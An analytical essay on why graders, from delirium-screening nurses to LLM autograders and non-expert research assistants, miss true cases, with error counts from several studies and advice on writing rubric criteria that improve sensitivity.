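The scoring rule requires several criteria at once, which probably helps explain why so many of the nurses' errors are misses. Poor training explains only why they make errors. Suppose a nurse recognises each criterion 70% of the time when it is present, and errs independently on each. For a patient who has all four, the chance of a positive result is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.91, or 45%, where 0.91 is the chance of recognising at least one of the last two criteria. Suppose the nurse also wrongly marks an absent criterion as present 10% of the time. A patient who has none of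 the four will get a positive result about once in 500 assessments. False alarms are more frequent in practice, because many patients without delirium have one or two of the criteria. Still, when nurses judge single criteria with mediocre accuracy, a strict rule produces high specificity and low sensitivity.

Implementation, meaning whether and how staff use the checklist, is harder to separate from training. The nurses in *Limitations and practicalities of CAM-ICU implementation*, a Dutch study, expected the checklist to take a lot of time and not help them recognise delirium. Ten of them received training and then taught the others. A grader who thinks the rubric is pointless may fill it in to match an impression they have already formed, and second-hand training can pass on mistakes along with the method.

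Hospitals have tried several remedies. Azevedo, Rocha and colleagues (2016), in *PDCA for increasing effective use of CAM-ICU for delirium screening*, describe a programme in São Paulo that retrained nurses until they scored above 90% on a test. *Monitoring Delirium in the ICU* recommends spot checks by nurses who know the checklist especially well, to find out which parts their colleagues misunderstand. Cavallazzi and colleagues cite a study in which bedside nurses agreed poorly with a research assessor at first, but very well once a training programme was under way. This is encouraging, but agreement with one assessor is a weaker test than comparison with an expert panel.

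Chanques and colleagues excluded people with existing cognitive disorders or brain injury, which probably made the remaining cases easier to judge. But patient mix can't explain the gap between the two graders in the Arabic study, because they assessed almost the same group. The nurse found 50 of 68 delirious patients and the intensivist found 38 of 68. The confidence intervals overlap (63% to 84% for the nurse and 44% to 68% for the intensivist), so chance may account for some of the difference. Even so, the result doesn't support the idea that a more highly qualified grader will find more cases.

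In the French study, the patients' own nurses, relying on their impression alone, had a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 89%. They found a larger share of cases without a checklist than the nurses in the ten-unit study found with one. The hospitals and patients were different, so this doesn't show that the checklist did harm, but it suggests that giving someone a checklist does very little to guarantee that they will find the cases.

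Sensitivity also depends on the choice of checklist. Cavallazzi and colleagues describe a study that tested three on 156 patients. The CAM-ICU had a sensitivity of 81% and the Nursing Delirium Screening Scale 83%, but the Delirium Detection Score found only 30% of cases, with a specificity of 91%. Overall, training in the particular instrument is the best-supported explanation for the 47%, though most of the support comes from comparing one hospital with another.

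### One question instead of a checklist

*Detection of delirium by nurses among long-term care residents with dementia* (Voyer, Richard and colleagues, 2008) reports an even lower sensitivity, but this is not further evidence against checklists, because the nurses did not use one. An interviewer asked each nurse at the end of the day a single question about the resident's mental state, with four possible answers: as usual, more alert than usual, more confused than usual, or in delirium. Any answer except "as usual" counted as detection.

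A research assistant, rather than an expert panel, set the reference standard. She was also a nurse and had 15 hours of instruction on delirium and dementia. She watched each resident for seven hours, carried out at least three formal assessments and then completed the Confusion Assessment Method, from which the CAM-ICU was adapted. Of 151 residents in and around Quebec City, 108 were delirious by this standard. The nurses detected 14 of them (a sensitivity of 13%) and wrongly flagged 3 of the other 43 (a specificity of 93%). A week later they detected 20 of 107 and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 44.

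The nurses averaged 21 years of experience. They did better when asked about individual symptoms, recognising between 32% and 58% of them in the first round. Voyer and colleagues suggest that nurses saw the signs but did not know how they add up to a diagnosis. A rubric with a scoring rule provides that knowledge.

Another possible explanation for some of the 94 misses in the first round is that the nurses and the research assistant were judging different things. The research assistant did not know what the residents had been like before, so the study counted a resident as delirious if the symptoms either began suddenly or fluctuated. The nurses were asked about change from the usual. If the attention of a resident with severe dementia had fluctuated for months, a nurse could truthfully answer "as usual" and the study would record a miss. Evaluators can run into the same problem if experts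 judge whether a plan would work while non-experts judge whether it looks complete.

Voyer and colleagues also discuss a hospital study in which nurses filled in a form based on the Confusion Assessment Method after being invited to an hour-long information session. The nurses' sensitivity was 24% for definite delirium and 67% for probable delirium. Only 12% of the patients in this study had dementia, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the form.

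### A questionnaire that misses the point

Sensitivity was also low in a study of a different condition, where "positive" means that the patient lacks the capacity to consent to treatment. Fassassi, Bianchi and colleagues (2009), in *Assessment of the capacity to consent to treatment*, studied 195 patients on a general medical ward in Lausanne. Thirty-eight were plainly incapable, for instance because they were unconscious, and the researchers did not assess them further. A single senior psychiatrist, who followed published guidelines and whom a colleague supervised at the start, judged that 14 of the other 157 were also incapable.

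A research fellow gave these 157 patients the Silberfeld questionnaire, a structured instrument that scores the patient's answers rather than an observer's judgements. The fellow reads out two short clinical stories, asks nine questions about them and then asks the same questions about the patient's own treatment. The interview takes 30 to 45 minutes, and a score below 6 out of 10 counts as incapable. The questionnaire identified 5 of the 14 incapable patients, a sensitivity of 36%, and wrongly flagged 12 of the 143 capable ones, a specificity of 92%. Because there were so few incapable patients, the 95% interval for the sensitivity runs from roughly 13% to 65%.

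One patient scored 29 out of 30 on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a standard test of cognition that the fellow also gave. The psychiatrist found her incapable of consenting because a delusion was leading her to refuse tests for a breast tumour. The examination measures memory, orientation and similar abilities, which were fine in her case, so no amount of training in how to give it would have revealed her incapacity.

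The study also shows how much sensitivity depends on which cases an evaluator includes. If the researchers had counted the 38 obvious patients as successes for the questionnaire, its sensitivity would have been 43 out of 52, or 83%. An evaluator can inflate a grader's measured sensitivity in the same way by filling a calibration set with true cases that anyone would recognise.

The medical team used no checklist. The resident, the nurse and the chief resident each answered yes or no to whether the patient could consent. Fassassi and colleagues report that the team's majority decision had a sensitivity of 79% and a specificity of 94%, both higher than the questionnaire's. They conclude that shared clinical judgement is the best available method.

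The team's reported sensitivity of 79% is inconsistent with the individual sensitivities in the paper. Those correspond to 5 of the 14 incapable patients for the resident, 7 for the nurse and 8 for the chief resident, or 20 correct votes in total. A majority needs two votes per patient, so the team could have identified at most 10 patients (71%) by majority, but 79% means 11. Either the team's decision followed some other rule or one of the figures is wrong, so the result is poor evidence for majority voting. The three clinicians disagreed about 22 patients, including 11 of the 14 whom the psychiatrist judged incapable, so a hospital could have found most of the incapable patients by referring only those 22 to a psychiatrist.

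### How summary figures hide the misses

The 77% agreement in the ten-unit study looks mediocre because 41% of the patients were delirious. True cases are often much rarer in a capability evaluation. If graders with the same sensitivity and specificity as those nurses assess 2,000 answers, of which 5% are true cases, they produce the running example's 47 hits, 53 misses and 38 false alarms, with an accuracy of 95.5%.

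A grader who marked every answer negative without reading it would score 95.0%. All the work of the real grader adds nine correct grades, because the 47 hits come at the price of 38 false alarms. The reason is clear from the formula:

accuracy = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

At a prevalence of 5%, sensitivity has one twentieth of the weight in overall accuracy. A grader who found all 100 true cases instead of 47, with no change in false alarms, would gain less than three percentage points of accuracy.

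The Silberfeld questionnaire does even worse by this comparison. It was correct for 136 of 157 patients (87%), while a doctor who assumed that every patient could consent would have been correct for 91%.

Negative predictive value is misleading in a similar way, because it can be high even when most cases are missed. In the running example it is 97%, but 95% of the answers were not true cases to begin with, so the grading raised the figure by only two points. The long-term care study shows how strongly the figure depends on prevalence. With 72% of residents delirious, the nurses' negative predictive value was 30% and their accuracy 36%, which made the problem obvious. If 5% had been delirious and the nurses had judged with the same sensitivity and specificity, their negative predictive value would have been 95% and their accuracy 89%, even though they would still have missed 87% of the cases.

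The share of answers graded positive can be close to the true share because misses and false alarms offset each other, as in the running example (4.25% against a true 5%). For this grader, they would cancel exactly if about 3.6% of the answers were true cases. The reported share would then be correct, even though the grader would have missed more than half of the true cases and a large part of the positive grades would be wrong. A match between the graders' overall rate and the experts' is therefore no evidence that they picked the same answers.

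Kappa does better, since the grader who always says "no" scores zero, but it still doesn't distinguish misses from false alarms. The table compares that grader and the one in the running example with a more lenient grader, who finds 90 of the 100 true cases but raises 156 false alarms.

| | Always "no" | Running example | Lenient grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95.0% | 95.5% | 91.7% |
| Negative predictive value | 95.0% | 97.2% | 99.4% |
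| Share graded positive (true share 5%) | 0% | 4.25% | 12.3% |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Specificity | 100% | 98% | 92% |
| Sensitivity | 0% | 47% | 90% |

The lenient grader is the least accurate of the three, and kappa doesn't distinguish that grader from one who misses half the cases. But the lenient grader is the best choice for a company that wants to know whether its model is dangerous, if an expert rereads the 246 positive grades.

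Sensitivity shows the problem directly, and readers should look for the counts behind it, since 35 of 75 is far more informative than 5 of 14. If a paper gives only accuracy, readers can quickly compare it with the score for always saying "no". Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, is 72.5% in the running example, against 50% for the grader who always says "no". The 72.5% at least looks unimpressive, but it doesn't show which kind of error is responsible.

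Readers can also use the counts to catch errors in the text. Voyer and colleagues write in their discussion that nurses who identified delirium were right in 93% of cases, but 93% is the specificity. The nurses were right in 14 of 17 cases, or 82%. Fassassi and colleagues swap the sensitivity and specificity of the Mini-Mental State Examination between their table and their discussion.

These figures can reveal misses only if experts have also judged items that the graders marked negative. If the delirium experts had visited only the 37 patients whom nurses had flagged, they would have confirmed 35 of them and seen none of the cases the nurses missed.

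## Non-expert people and language models as graders of AI answers

Studies of non-specialist people grading AI answers very rarely seem to report full error counts like those from the ten-unit delirium study. The closest is the RAND pilot by Dev and colleagues, in which research assistants graded answers that three biologists had already scored, but its published results give only the average size of the errors. Several studies of autograders from 2025 and 2026 do include error counts, and they show that some autograders accept nearly every answer while others reject many good ones.

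### The RAND pilot

The 48 biology answers came from BioTAQ (Biology Techniques and Questions), a benchmark in which each question has its own list of 1 to 22 criteria. Persaud and colleagues, who built it, found in a preliminary check that their autograder graded about as well as human experts, and they called for a more rigorous study of its accuracy.

Dev and colleagues used the average of the three biologists' scores as the reference. Each research assistant graded all 48 answers, scoring each criterion 0 or 1. They received no training because the biologists had received none. The three administrative assistants first practised on eight essay questions and saw the expert score after each. Each then graded a different set of 47 school essays, 141 in total, on a scale from 1 to 6.

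The pilot measures grading error as the normalized mean absolute error. This is the absolute difference between the grader's score and the experts' average score, divided by the range of the scale and averaged over all answers. If the experts' average for an answer is 5 points out of 6 and a grader gives it 4, the error for that answer is 1/6, or 0.167.

The research assistants had an average error of 0.187 on BioTAQ (95% confidence interval 0.156 to 0.222), which would be a little more than one point on a six-point rubric. GPT-4.1, the main autograder in the comparison, had an error of 0.120 (0.086 to 0.163). On the essays, the administrative assistants' error was 0.159 and GPT-4.1's was 0.134.

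Dev and colleagues then used regressions to test whether the autograder's advantage could be due to chance. In the simplest regression, GPT-4.1's error was 5.3 percentage points lower than the non-experts' on BioTAQ and 3.7 points lower on the essays, and both differences were statistically significant. When they added controls for individual graders, the difference on the essays was still significant at 3.0 points, but the difference on BioTAQ fell to 1.5 points and was no longer significant.

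The controls make the biology result hard to interpret. The regression controls for differences between individual people, so it has to take one person as the baseline when it compares people with the autograder. The baseline error is 0.137, well below the research assistants' average of 0.187. The 1.5-point difference therefore probably compares GPT-4.1 with one of the better research assistants, in which case the other two averaged about 0.21. With only three people who differ that much, an evaluator can't predict how a fourth would grade. The essay figures are also puzzling, because the simplest regression puts the non-experts' average error at 0.132 instead of 0.159.

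Dev and colleagues repeatedly call their study a small, preliminary pilot and ask for larger samples. They recruited graders from whoever was eligible and available at their own institution. By their own calculation, the study could reliably detect only differences of at least 8.0 points on BioTAQ and 3.5 points on the essays. They describe GPT-4.1's accuracy on BioTAQ as equivalent to the non-experts', but a study this small can't establish equivalence.

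It is also unclear whether the research assistants graded without outside help. According to the main text, their instructions discouraged web searches, but according to an appendix, they were neither encouraged to use the internet or AI tools nor discouraged from doing so. If any of them pasted answers into a chatbot, some of the "non-expert" grades came from a language model.

### What an average error leaves out

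A mean absolute error doesn't distinguish a grader who misses good answers from one who gives credit to bad ones. Suppose two people grade ten answers with the pH meter rubric. The experts gave five of the answers 5 points, just enough to pass, and the other five 4 points. One grader gives every answer a point less than the experts did, and the other a point more. Both have a mean absolute error of one point, but the first fails all ten answers and the second passes them all.

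Both graders have a mean absolute error of 0.167, but the strict one fails all ten answers (0% sensitivity, 100% specificity) and the lenient one passes all ten (100% sensitivity, 0% specificity). A third grader, who gives 6 points to the answers that should pass and 2 points to the rest, has a larger error (0.25) but gets every verdict right.

Dev and colleagues also chart the average bias of each autograder, which shows whether its scores tend to be too high or too low. However, an average bias near zero could come from accurate grading or from large errors in both directions that cancel out. An evaluator would need the individual scores and a cut-off to work out how many good answers the autograders failed.

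Some of the measured error comes from disagreement among the three biologists. If only one of them awarded a criterion, its reference score is a third of a point, which a grader who must choose 0 or 1 can't match. It would be useful to know how much each biologist's scores differed from the other two's, since non-experts couldn't be expected to do much better.

The choice of answers may matter more. All 48 came from Mistral-7B, a small and now dated language model, so strong answers are probably scarce. If so, nobody could estimate sensitivity precisely even from complete counts. Weak answers can also make a poor grader look good. If the biologists awarded an average of 19% of the points, a grader who gave every answer zero without reading it would have an error of 0.19, about the same as the research assistants. A stronger model's answers could be harder to grade because they may be correct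 in ways the rubric doesn't cover, and this set can't be used to test that.

Other comparisons of lay and expert graders have similar gaps. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowdworkers, language models and three communication experts rated conversations on the same criteria. Each expert gave 1,050 ratings, and the median expert rating was the reference. The comparison measures how reliably the groups agreed, so it doesn't give a sensitivity.

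*What Users Cannot See* (2026), on emotional support from chatbots, also reports agreement between autograders and experts. Two autograders had weighted kappas (which penalise large disagreements more than small ones) of 0.63 to 0.72 against the average of two experts' scores. The experts agreed well with each other on whether a reply soothed the user (0.80) but poorly on the quality labelled "Endorse" (0.40).

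People without specialist training can grade consistently when they have the correct answer in front of them. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) is a benchmark of questions about statutes. Two of its authors graded a model's replies using the official answers and the relevant legal documents, and their grades agreed with a kappa of 0.88. They considered specialised legal expertise unnecessary for this task, which is plausible for short factual questions. However, the kappa measures only their agreement with each other, so it does not show whether a lawyer would have given the same grades.

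### One whole rubric or one criterion at a time

Dev and colleagues also compared ways of giving a rubric to an autograder. The simplest is to put the whole rubric and the answer into a single prompt and ask for a score. In the item-by-item method, each prompt contains one criterion, the autograder replies 0 or 1, and a program adds up the results. The third method is for rubrics that describe overall quality instead of listing criteria: another language model breaks the description into weighted sub-criteria, and the autograder scores those. The table gives the mean absolute errors.

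| Autograder | BioTAQ, whole rubric | BioTAQ, item by item | Essays, whole rubric | Essays, decomposed criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.134 | 0.136 |
| GPT-4o | 0.131 | 0.146 | 0.119 | 0.155 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.152 | 0.136 | 0.128 | 0.142 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.175 | 0.148 | 0.129 | 0.167 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 | 0.155 | 0.136 | 0.180 |

On BioTAQ, the two larger models did slightly better when grading with the whole rubric, and the three smaller ones did better when grading item by item. Only the difference for Claude 3.5 Haiku is large compared with the confidence intervals. With the whole rubric, Claude 3.5 Haiku was less accurate than the research assistants. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle to apply many criteria at once. Item-by-item grading also had smaller errors on questions with longer lists of criteria, although very few questions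 had more than 16.

Decomposing the essay rubric made every model less accurate, though GPT-4.1's accuracy barely fell. The weights are one possible reason, because an algorithm fitted them to 85 essays written by a language model, and those essays may not resemble real school essays.

In another test, TwistDNA, the autograders read 70 logs of AI agents trying to order a DNA sequence through a supplier's software interface. One of three biologists had scored each log from 0 to 6. All five models had smaller errors when they graded with the whole rubric than when they graded item by item. GPT-4.1's error was 0.038 with the whole rubric and 0.086 item by item.

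One result on these logs suggests that a low average error is weak evidence of good grading. Dev and colleagues also used software to search for better prompts. With the resulting prompts, four different models had exactly the same error, 0.188, and their results in the significance tests were identical to four decimal places. Most likely, all four models gave every log the same score. If so, a grader whose scores don't depend on the logs' content can have an error of 0.188 on this test, about the same as the research assistants' error on BioTAQ.

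Dev and colleagues recommend the whole-rubric method as the default, with the item-by-item method as an option for small models and long lists. That is sensible for keeping the average error low, but the results don't show whether it also finds more true cases. The five models date from 2024 and 2025, and none is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before replying.

The number of grades on the scale also affects accuracy. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), autograders were effective when they chose between two grades but had more trouble with three or five. On the five-grade scale, the model marked many answers "partially correct" whose reference label was "irrelevant". A mean absolute error would not have shown that these errors were lenient.

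### Autograders that approve almost everything

The clearest evidence of leniency comes from Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*. They collected 366 incorrect Python programs students had written for 69 assignments, and had 14 language models write comments to help the students fix their mistakes. The same 14 models then judged whether each comment was valid. Human experts labelled all the comments from six of the models, counting a comment as invalid if its suggestion was wrong or it referred to code the student hadn't written.

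Most of the autograders accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. These rates are their sensitivity and specificity when a valid comment is the positive class, and they are nearly the reverse of the delirium nurses' pattern.

Accuracy is as misleading here as in the running example. Only 453 of the 5,973 comments that experts labelled (7.6%) were invalid, so approving every comment unread would be correct more often (92%) than an autograder with these rates (91%). Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the largest share of invalid comments (a specificity of 53.5%) but had the lowest sensitivity (83.8%). In 1,000 comments with the same mix, it would reject about 41 invalid ones and 150 valid ones.

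The prompt may explain part of the bias. It attributed the comments to a teaching assistant, and its worked example, as printed, shows a comment that deserves approval. But the prompt also warned that comments might be invalid, and a human grader would probably have heeded that warning more often.

Jain and colleagues tried two remedies and judged both by how accurately they estimated the share of each model's comments that was valid. The worst single autograder was off by 17.6 percentage points for one of the six models. A majority vote of all 14 autograders had a maximum error of 14.8 points, which fell to 4.8 after the researchers repaired replies in the wrong format. A veto, which counts a comment as invalid if at least four of the 14 autograders reject it, had a maximum error of 2.8 points.

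The veto was much less effective at identifying individual invalid comments. Its specificity was 30.9%, compared with 19.2% for the majority vote, so it still accepted more than two thirds of the invalid comments. The estimates were good mainly because the errors cancelled out. In 1,000 comments, the veto would wrongly accept about 53 invalid ones and wrongly reject about 42 valid ones, giving an estimate of 93.5% valid when the true figure was 92.4%.

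A stricter veto couldn't have solved the problem, because more than a quarter of the invalid comments were accepted by all 14 autograders. If the autograders had erred independently, each with a specificity of 25%, only about 2% would have been. Jain and colleagues also needed the human labels to find that four votes was the best threshold, and another task may need a different one.

The second remedy is to estimate how lenient each autograder is and correct for it. The share of a model's comments that an autograder accepts depends on the share that is valid and on the autograder's sensitivity and specificity. Each of the 14 models graded comments from all 14, which gives 196 observed shares and 42 unknowns (14 true shares, 14 sensitivities and 14 specificities). Jain and colleagues searched for the values that best fit the observed shares, while penalising values that strayed from the human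 labels. They gave specificity ten times as much weight as sensitivity in this penalty because the autograders were weakest on specificity.

Without human labels, the method was off by as much as 15.8 points, because the fit reproduced the autograders' leniency. With labels for one model's comments, it was about as accurate as the veto, and with labels for five models, its maximum error fell to 1.2 points. The comparison with the veto's 2.8 points may slightly favor the method, because calibrating on five of the six labelled models leaves only one for testing, and a maximum over one model tends to be smaller than a maximum over six.

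The method assumes that an autograder is equally lenient towards every model, but Jain and colleagues acknowledge that leniency may depend on the kind of mistake and on which model made it. A more capable model may make mistakes that are harder to notice, and the correction would then overestimate how many of its comments are valid. The correction also doesn't identify which comments are wrong, so it can't help an evaluator find the dangerous answers in a set.

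### A case where an autograder misses violations

When an evaluation looks for faults instead of successes, a lenient autograder misses real faults. In *UDHRBench*, Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026) put 1,124 questions about human rights to four chatbots. Two annotators with backgrounds in human rights, political science and ethics labelled the responses as consistent or inconsistent with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Four language models then judged the same responses. The table shows the models' results when the prompt named the principles they should apply, with a violation as the positive class.

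| Autograder | Violations caught | Sensitivity | Acceptable responses wrongly flagged | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 986 of 1,098 | 90% | 252 of 2,258 | 89% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 900 of 1,098 | 82% | 195 of 2,258 | 91% |
| Grok-4-1-fast | 869 of 1,098 | 79% | 153 of 2,258 | 93% |
| Fanar | 110 of 428 | 26% | 16 of 1,809 | 99% |

Fanar, a model developed in Qatar, rarely raised a false alarm but missed about three quarters of the violations it judged, a pattern similar to that of the delirium nurses. Its weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores for the two classes in proportion to their size, was 0.82, so a summary figure again obscures how many violations were missed.

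Fanar's row in the table has smaller totals because a safety filter stopped it from judging a third of the responses, including 670 of the 1,098 violations. Counting the blocked responses as "no violation found" lowers Fanar's sensitivity to 10%, while counting them as warnings raises sensitivity to 71% but lowers specificity to 79%. Anyone who uses autograders on dangerous material will also have to decide how to count blocked responses, because models are most likely to refuse to grade the answers that most need grading.

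The violations were seldom obvious. Most of the faulty responses argued calmly from efficiency or statistics, for example in favour of detaining someone for a crime they had not yet committed. Catching them required paying attention to the argument, much as a grader has to notice the one wrong step in an otherwise competent laboratory plan.

Adding four worked examples to the prompt raised Fanar's sensitivity from 26% to 45% and lowered its specificity from 99% to 97%. GPT-4o-mini, which had been the most likely to flag violations, became slightly less likely to flag them. Raad and colleagues conclude that examples mostly change how strict an autograder is and do less to improve how well it distinguishes violations from acceptable responses.

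The reference labels behind these figures are weaker than those in the delirium study. The two annotators divided the responses between them, so most labels came from one person's judgement, and the same two people had written the questions. When they rechecked 270 of each other's labels, they agreed on 82%. Raad and colleagues also left borderline responses out of the counts, which probably makes every autograder look better than it would in practice. When those responses had to be classified one way or the other, GPT-4o-mini labelled 62% of them as violations and Fanar 9%.

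### Lenient and strict autograders

Fanar and the autograders that judged programming comments all approved too much, but the class that counts as positive differs. Lenience produces false positives in a capability evaluation, where approving an answer means saying that the capability is present, and false negatives in a search for violations, where approving means saying that there is no violation.

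Other autograders are too strict. In *Beyond Case Law*, the autograder and the human graders both accepted 61.2% of the answers and both rejected 27.1%. The autograder rejected another 10.8% that the humans accepted, and accepted 0.9% that the humans rejected. Measured against the human grades, it accepted 85% of correct answers (its sensitivity) and rejected 97% of incorrect ones (its specificity). It tended to fail answers that were consistent with the official answer but lacked detail, so a capability evaluation that used an autograder like this would understate what the model can do.

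*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) describes an even stricter grader, a panel of language models that checked translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist texts. Measured against the author's labels for 500 passages, the panel found 97.4% of the faulty translations, but only 64.5% of the passages it flagged were faulty. These figures imply that it rejected about a third of the 310 good translations. The author deliberately included many difficult passages, so these rates may not hold for ordinary ones.

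The table shows these studies' results on a common scale. Its two columns of figures would be the sensitivity and specificity in a capability evaluation, where a good answer counts as a positive case.

| Autograder | Material | Good answers accepted | Bad answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most single models, Jain and colleagues | comments on student programs | over 96% | under 25% |
| Four-vote veto, Jain and colleagues | comments on student programs | 95.5% | 30.9% |
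| Fanar, Raad and colleagues | responses about human rights | 99% | 26% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Raad and colleagues | responses about human rights | 89% | 90% |
| *Beyond Case Law* | answers about statutes | 85% | 97% |
| Panel, *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* | translations from Pali | 67% | 97% |

The material differs from row to row, so the table can't show how much of the variation comes from the autograders. *RUMBA* (2026), a Russian-language test of how well chatbots remember facts about their users, gives a better comparison because two autograders graded the same benchmark. POLLUX wrongly lowered the verdict on 37 answers and wrongly raised it on 21, while DeepSeek-R1 wrongly lowered 11 and wrongly raised 36. Both made mistakes on only about 5% to 6% of the benchmark's questions, so their overall accuracy would not have shown that POLLUX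 was more often too harsh and DeepSeek-R1 more often too lenient.

The differences were smaller in two other studies. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), language models and biology experts rated the strength of evidence in research papers on microbes and cancer. Two Gemini models tended to rate it slightly higher than the experts did, while GPT-5 rated it slightly lower. *BLUEX v2* (2026), based on Brazilian university entrance exams, compared an autograder with two human reviewers on 200 decisions, each about a single criterion. The reviewers agreed with each other on 94.5% of the decisions and with the autograder on 87.0% and 89.5%. In most of its errors, the autograder gave credit where the reviewers had not.

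*BLUEX v2* calls this the preferable direction for a benchmark that ranks models, and a company that wants to rule out a dangerous capability might agree. But an evaluator can't assume that an autograder errs in this direction. The direction varies between grader models, even on the same benchmark, so an evaluator who switches to a newer autograder has to measure its errors again.

### Damaged answers and reversed criteria

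Evaluators can learn something about an autograder before any expert has graded an answer. In *RubricRobustness*, Sharma, Kenstler and Liu damaged answers and checked whether their scores fell. They used HealthBench and WildBench, a benchmark of more general questions. They reversed the meaning of sentences in some answers, deleted sentences from others, and added irrelevant sentences to others.

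Reversing sentences lowered the scores sharply, with slopes of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. Irrelevant text had much less effect, and often more than 35% of the sentences had to be affected before the score dropped by a quarter. This may be due as much to the rubrics as to the graders, although the lay summary of *RubricRobustness* treats it as a failure of the graders. If a rubric only lists what an answer should contain, an autograder that follows it faithfully has no basis for deducting points for padding.

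Whether padding should lower the score depends on the capability being tested. A few irrelevant sentences hardly matter in a test of whether a model knows the six steps for calibrating a pH meter, but they may matter a great deal in a test of whether a beginner could follow the instructions. A list of ten alternative procedures, only one of which works, would also matter a great deal in the second test, but a rubric that gives points for each correct step would give it full marks.

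The falling scores suggest that the autograders detected changes in an answer's meaning, but don't show that their grades depended on the criteria. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests this in 1,000 HealthBench conversations by keeping the answer the same and reversing the criterion. For example, "advises the patient to see a doctor" might become "does not advise the patient to see a doctor". An autograder that marked the original criterion as met should mark the reversed one as not met.

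The autograder changed its verdict as expected in only 16.8% of cases when the answers came from the language model Gemma, and in 32.2% when they came from another model, LLaMA. It kept its original verdict in the rest, which would make sense if it judged whether an answer seemed good and mostly ignored the criterion.

The figures probably overstate the problem, because some reversals shouldn't change the verdict. If the original criterion is "recommends aspirin" and the reversed one is "warns against aspirin", an answer that doesn't mention aspirin fails both. But such cases seem unlikely to account for most of the unchanged verdicts. Evaluators can avoid the ambiguity by reversing only criteria that the answer clearly meets. They can also test human graders this way, by mixing a few reversed criteria in with the ordinary ones.

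## Writing criteria that catch true cases

Even a careful grader will miss true cases if the rubric excludes them. To find out how it does so, the evaluator can collect the missed cases and see which criteria each one lost points on. The evaluator can then check for six causes, each of which produces a different pattern in the grades and needs a different fix.

### Six causes of missed cases

Some rubrics count an answer as positive only if it meets every criterion. Suppose a rubric has four required criteria, and a grader recognises each one 90% of the time when it is present. If the errors are independent, a fully correct answer passes only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). The table shows how this share falls as the number of required criteria grows.

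| Required criteria | Each recognised 90% of the time | 95% | 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 90% | 96% |
| 4 | 66% | 81% | 92% |
| 6 | 53% | 74% | 89% |
| 8 | 43% | 66% | 85% |

If the errors are related, the figure for four criteria at 90% can be anywhere from 60% (no answer has two errors) to 90% (all the errors fall on the same answers). Many near misses are a sign of this problem. With independent errors, 85% of the missed answers in the example would fall short by exactly one criterion.

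The evaluator can fix this by asking the experts, for each required criterion, whether an answer could lack it and still be a true case. Some "required" steps turn out to be good practice rather than necessary. If any three of the four criteria are enough, a fully correct answer passes 95% of the time. But if the experts say that all four are necessary, accepting three would pass incomplete answers, so the evaluator has to make each criterion easier to recognise instead.

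Graders also miss correct answers that use a method the rubric doesn't list. Rubric writers often start from one model answer and describe only one way to do the task. The missed answers then meet the criteria about the result but fail those about the method, and many of them use the same unlisted method. One unusual choice can also lose an answer several points. If one criterion expects the pH 7 buffer first and another expects the pH 4 buffer second, an answer that reverses the order fails both.

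German examination law protects examinees' rights by forbidding examiners to mark a defensible, consistently argued solution as wrong, or to count an error again in the steps that follow from it (Nagl, 2026, *SoK*). Nagl reviewed how people and language models grade legal answers and found no study that had tested an automatic grader of legal answers with defensible alternatives or follow-on errors, so nobody knows how many such answers these graders reject.

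Experts can prevent many of these misses by writing down what a step has to achieve and the accepted ways of achieving it. The proof-grading instructions in *QED-Nano* (2026) go further by having the grader match the steps of a different but valid proof to the rubric's checkpoints by their logical role and award the points. That requires a grader who can recognise a valid method, which a research assistant often can't. A non-expert needs the list of accepted methods and an instruction to flag any unlisted method that seems to reach the right result.

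Another option is to grade every answer twice. *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026) combines a fixed, step-by-step rubric with a flexible one that credits uncommon approaches, and keeps the higher score. The combined scores were more stable and closer to the teaching assistants' scores. Keeping the higher score can't lower sensitivity or raise specificity, so it suits an evaluator who worries more about misses than false positives.

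Experts can also test whether a criterion belongs in the rubric. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) illustrates this with a question asking which of 21, 27, 29 and 33 is prime. One proposed criterion required at least two separate reasoning steps. Editing a good answer to violate this criterion removed its whole justification and made it worse, so the criterion looked useful. But another good answer justified 29 in a single step, and splitting that step in two didn't improve it, so the criterion was unnecessary. A panel can run the same test by hand by taking a good answer that fails a criterion, changing only what the criterion requires, and deciding whether the answer is any better.

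The third cause is a criterion that takes expertise to judge, such as "the controls are adequate". Experts agree with one another on such a criterion, but the graders' sensitivity is low. If the experts disagree too, the problem is probably the wording or the task. The fix is to add the missing knowledge to the rubric as acceptable ranges, synonyms and common lookalikes. For the pH meter, the rubric could list "until the display stops drifting" and "until the ready symbol appears" under "waits for the reading to settle".

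That only works if the experts can foresee what correct answers will look like. In *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models*, Poličar, Curk and colleagues (2025) had six language models grade students' written answers in a bioinformatics course. The models were less accurate on harder questions, which the researchers think is probably because those questions attract answers too varied to anticipate. If the experts can't write down the signs that an answer meets a criterion, they should grade that criterion themselves.

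The fourth cause is graders' doubt, which can lower or raise a score depending on how the criterion is phrased. The grading prompt in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) allows only two replies, "present" and "not present", and an unsure grader will probably choose "not present". The answer then loses the points for an ordinary criterion, but it earns credit if the criterion describes a pitfall, because "not present" means that the answer avoided the pitfall.

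Yes-or-no grades can't show whether a grader marked a criterion "not met" because of doubt. To find out, the evaluator has to regrade a sample with a "cannot tell" option and count how many wrong "not met" marks change to "cannot tell". In the example with four required criteria, if half of the wrong marks came from doubt and somebody resolved those cases correctly, the share of fully correct answers that pass would rise from 66% to 81%.

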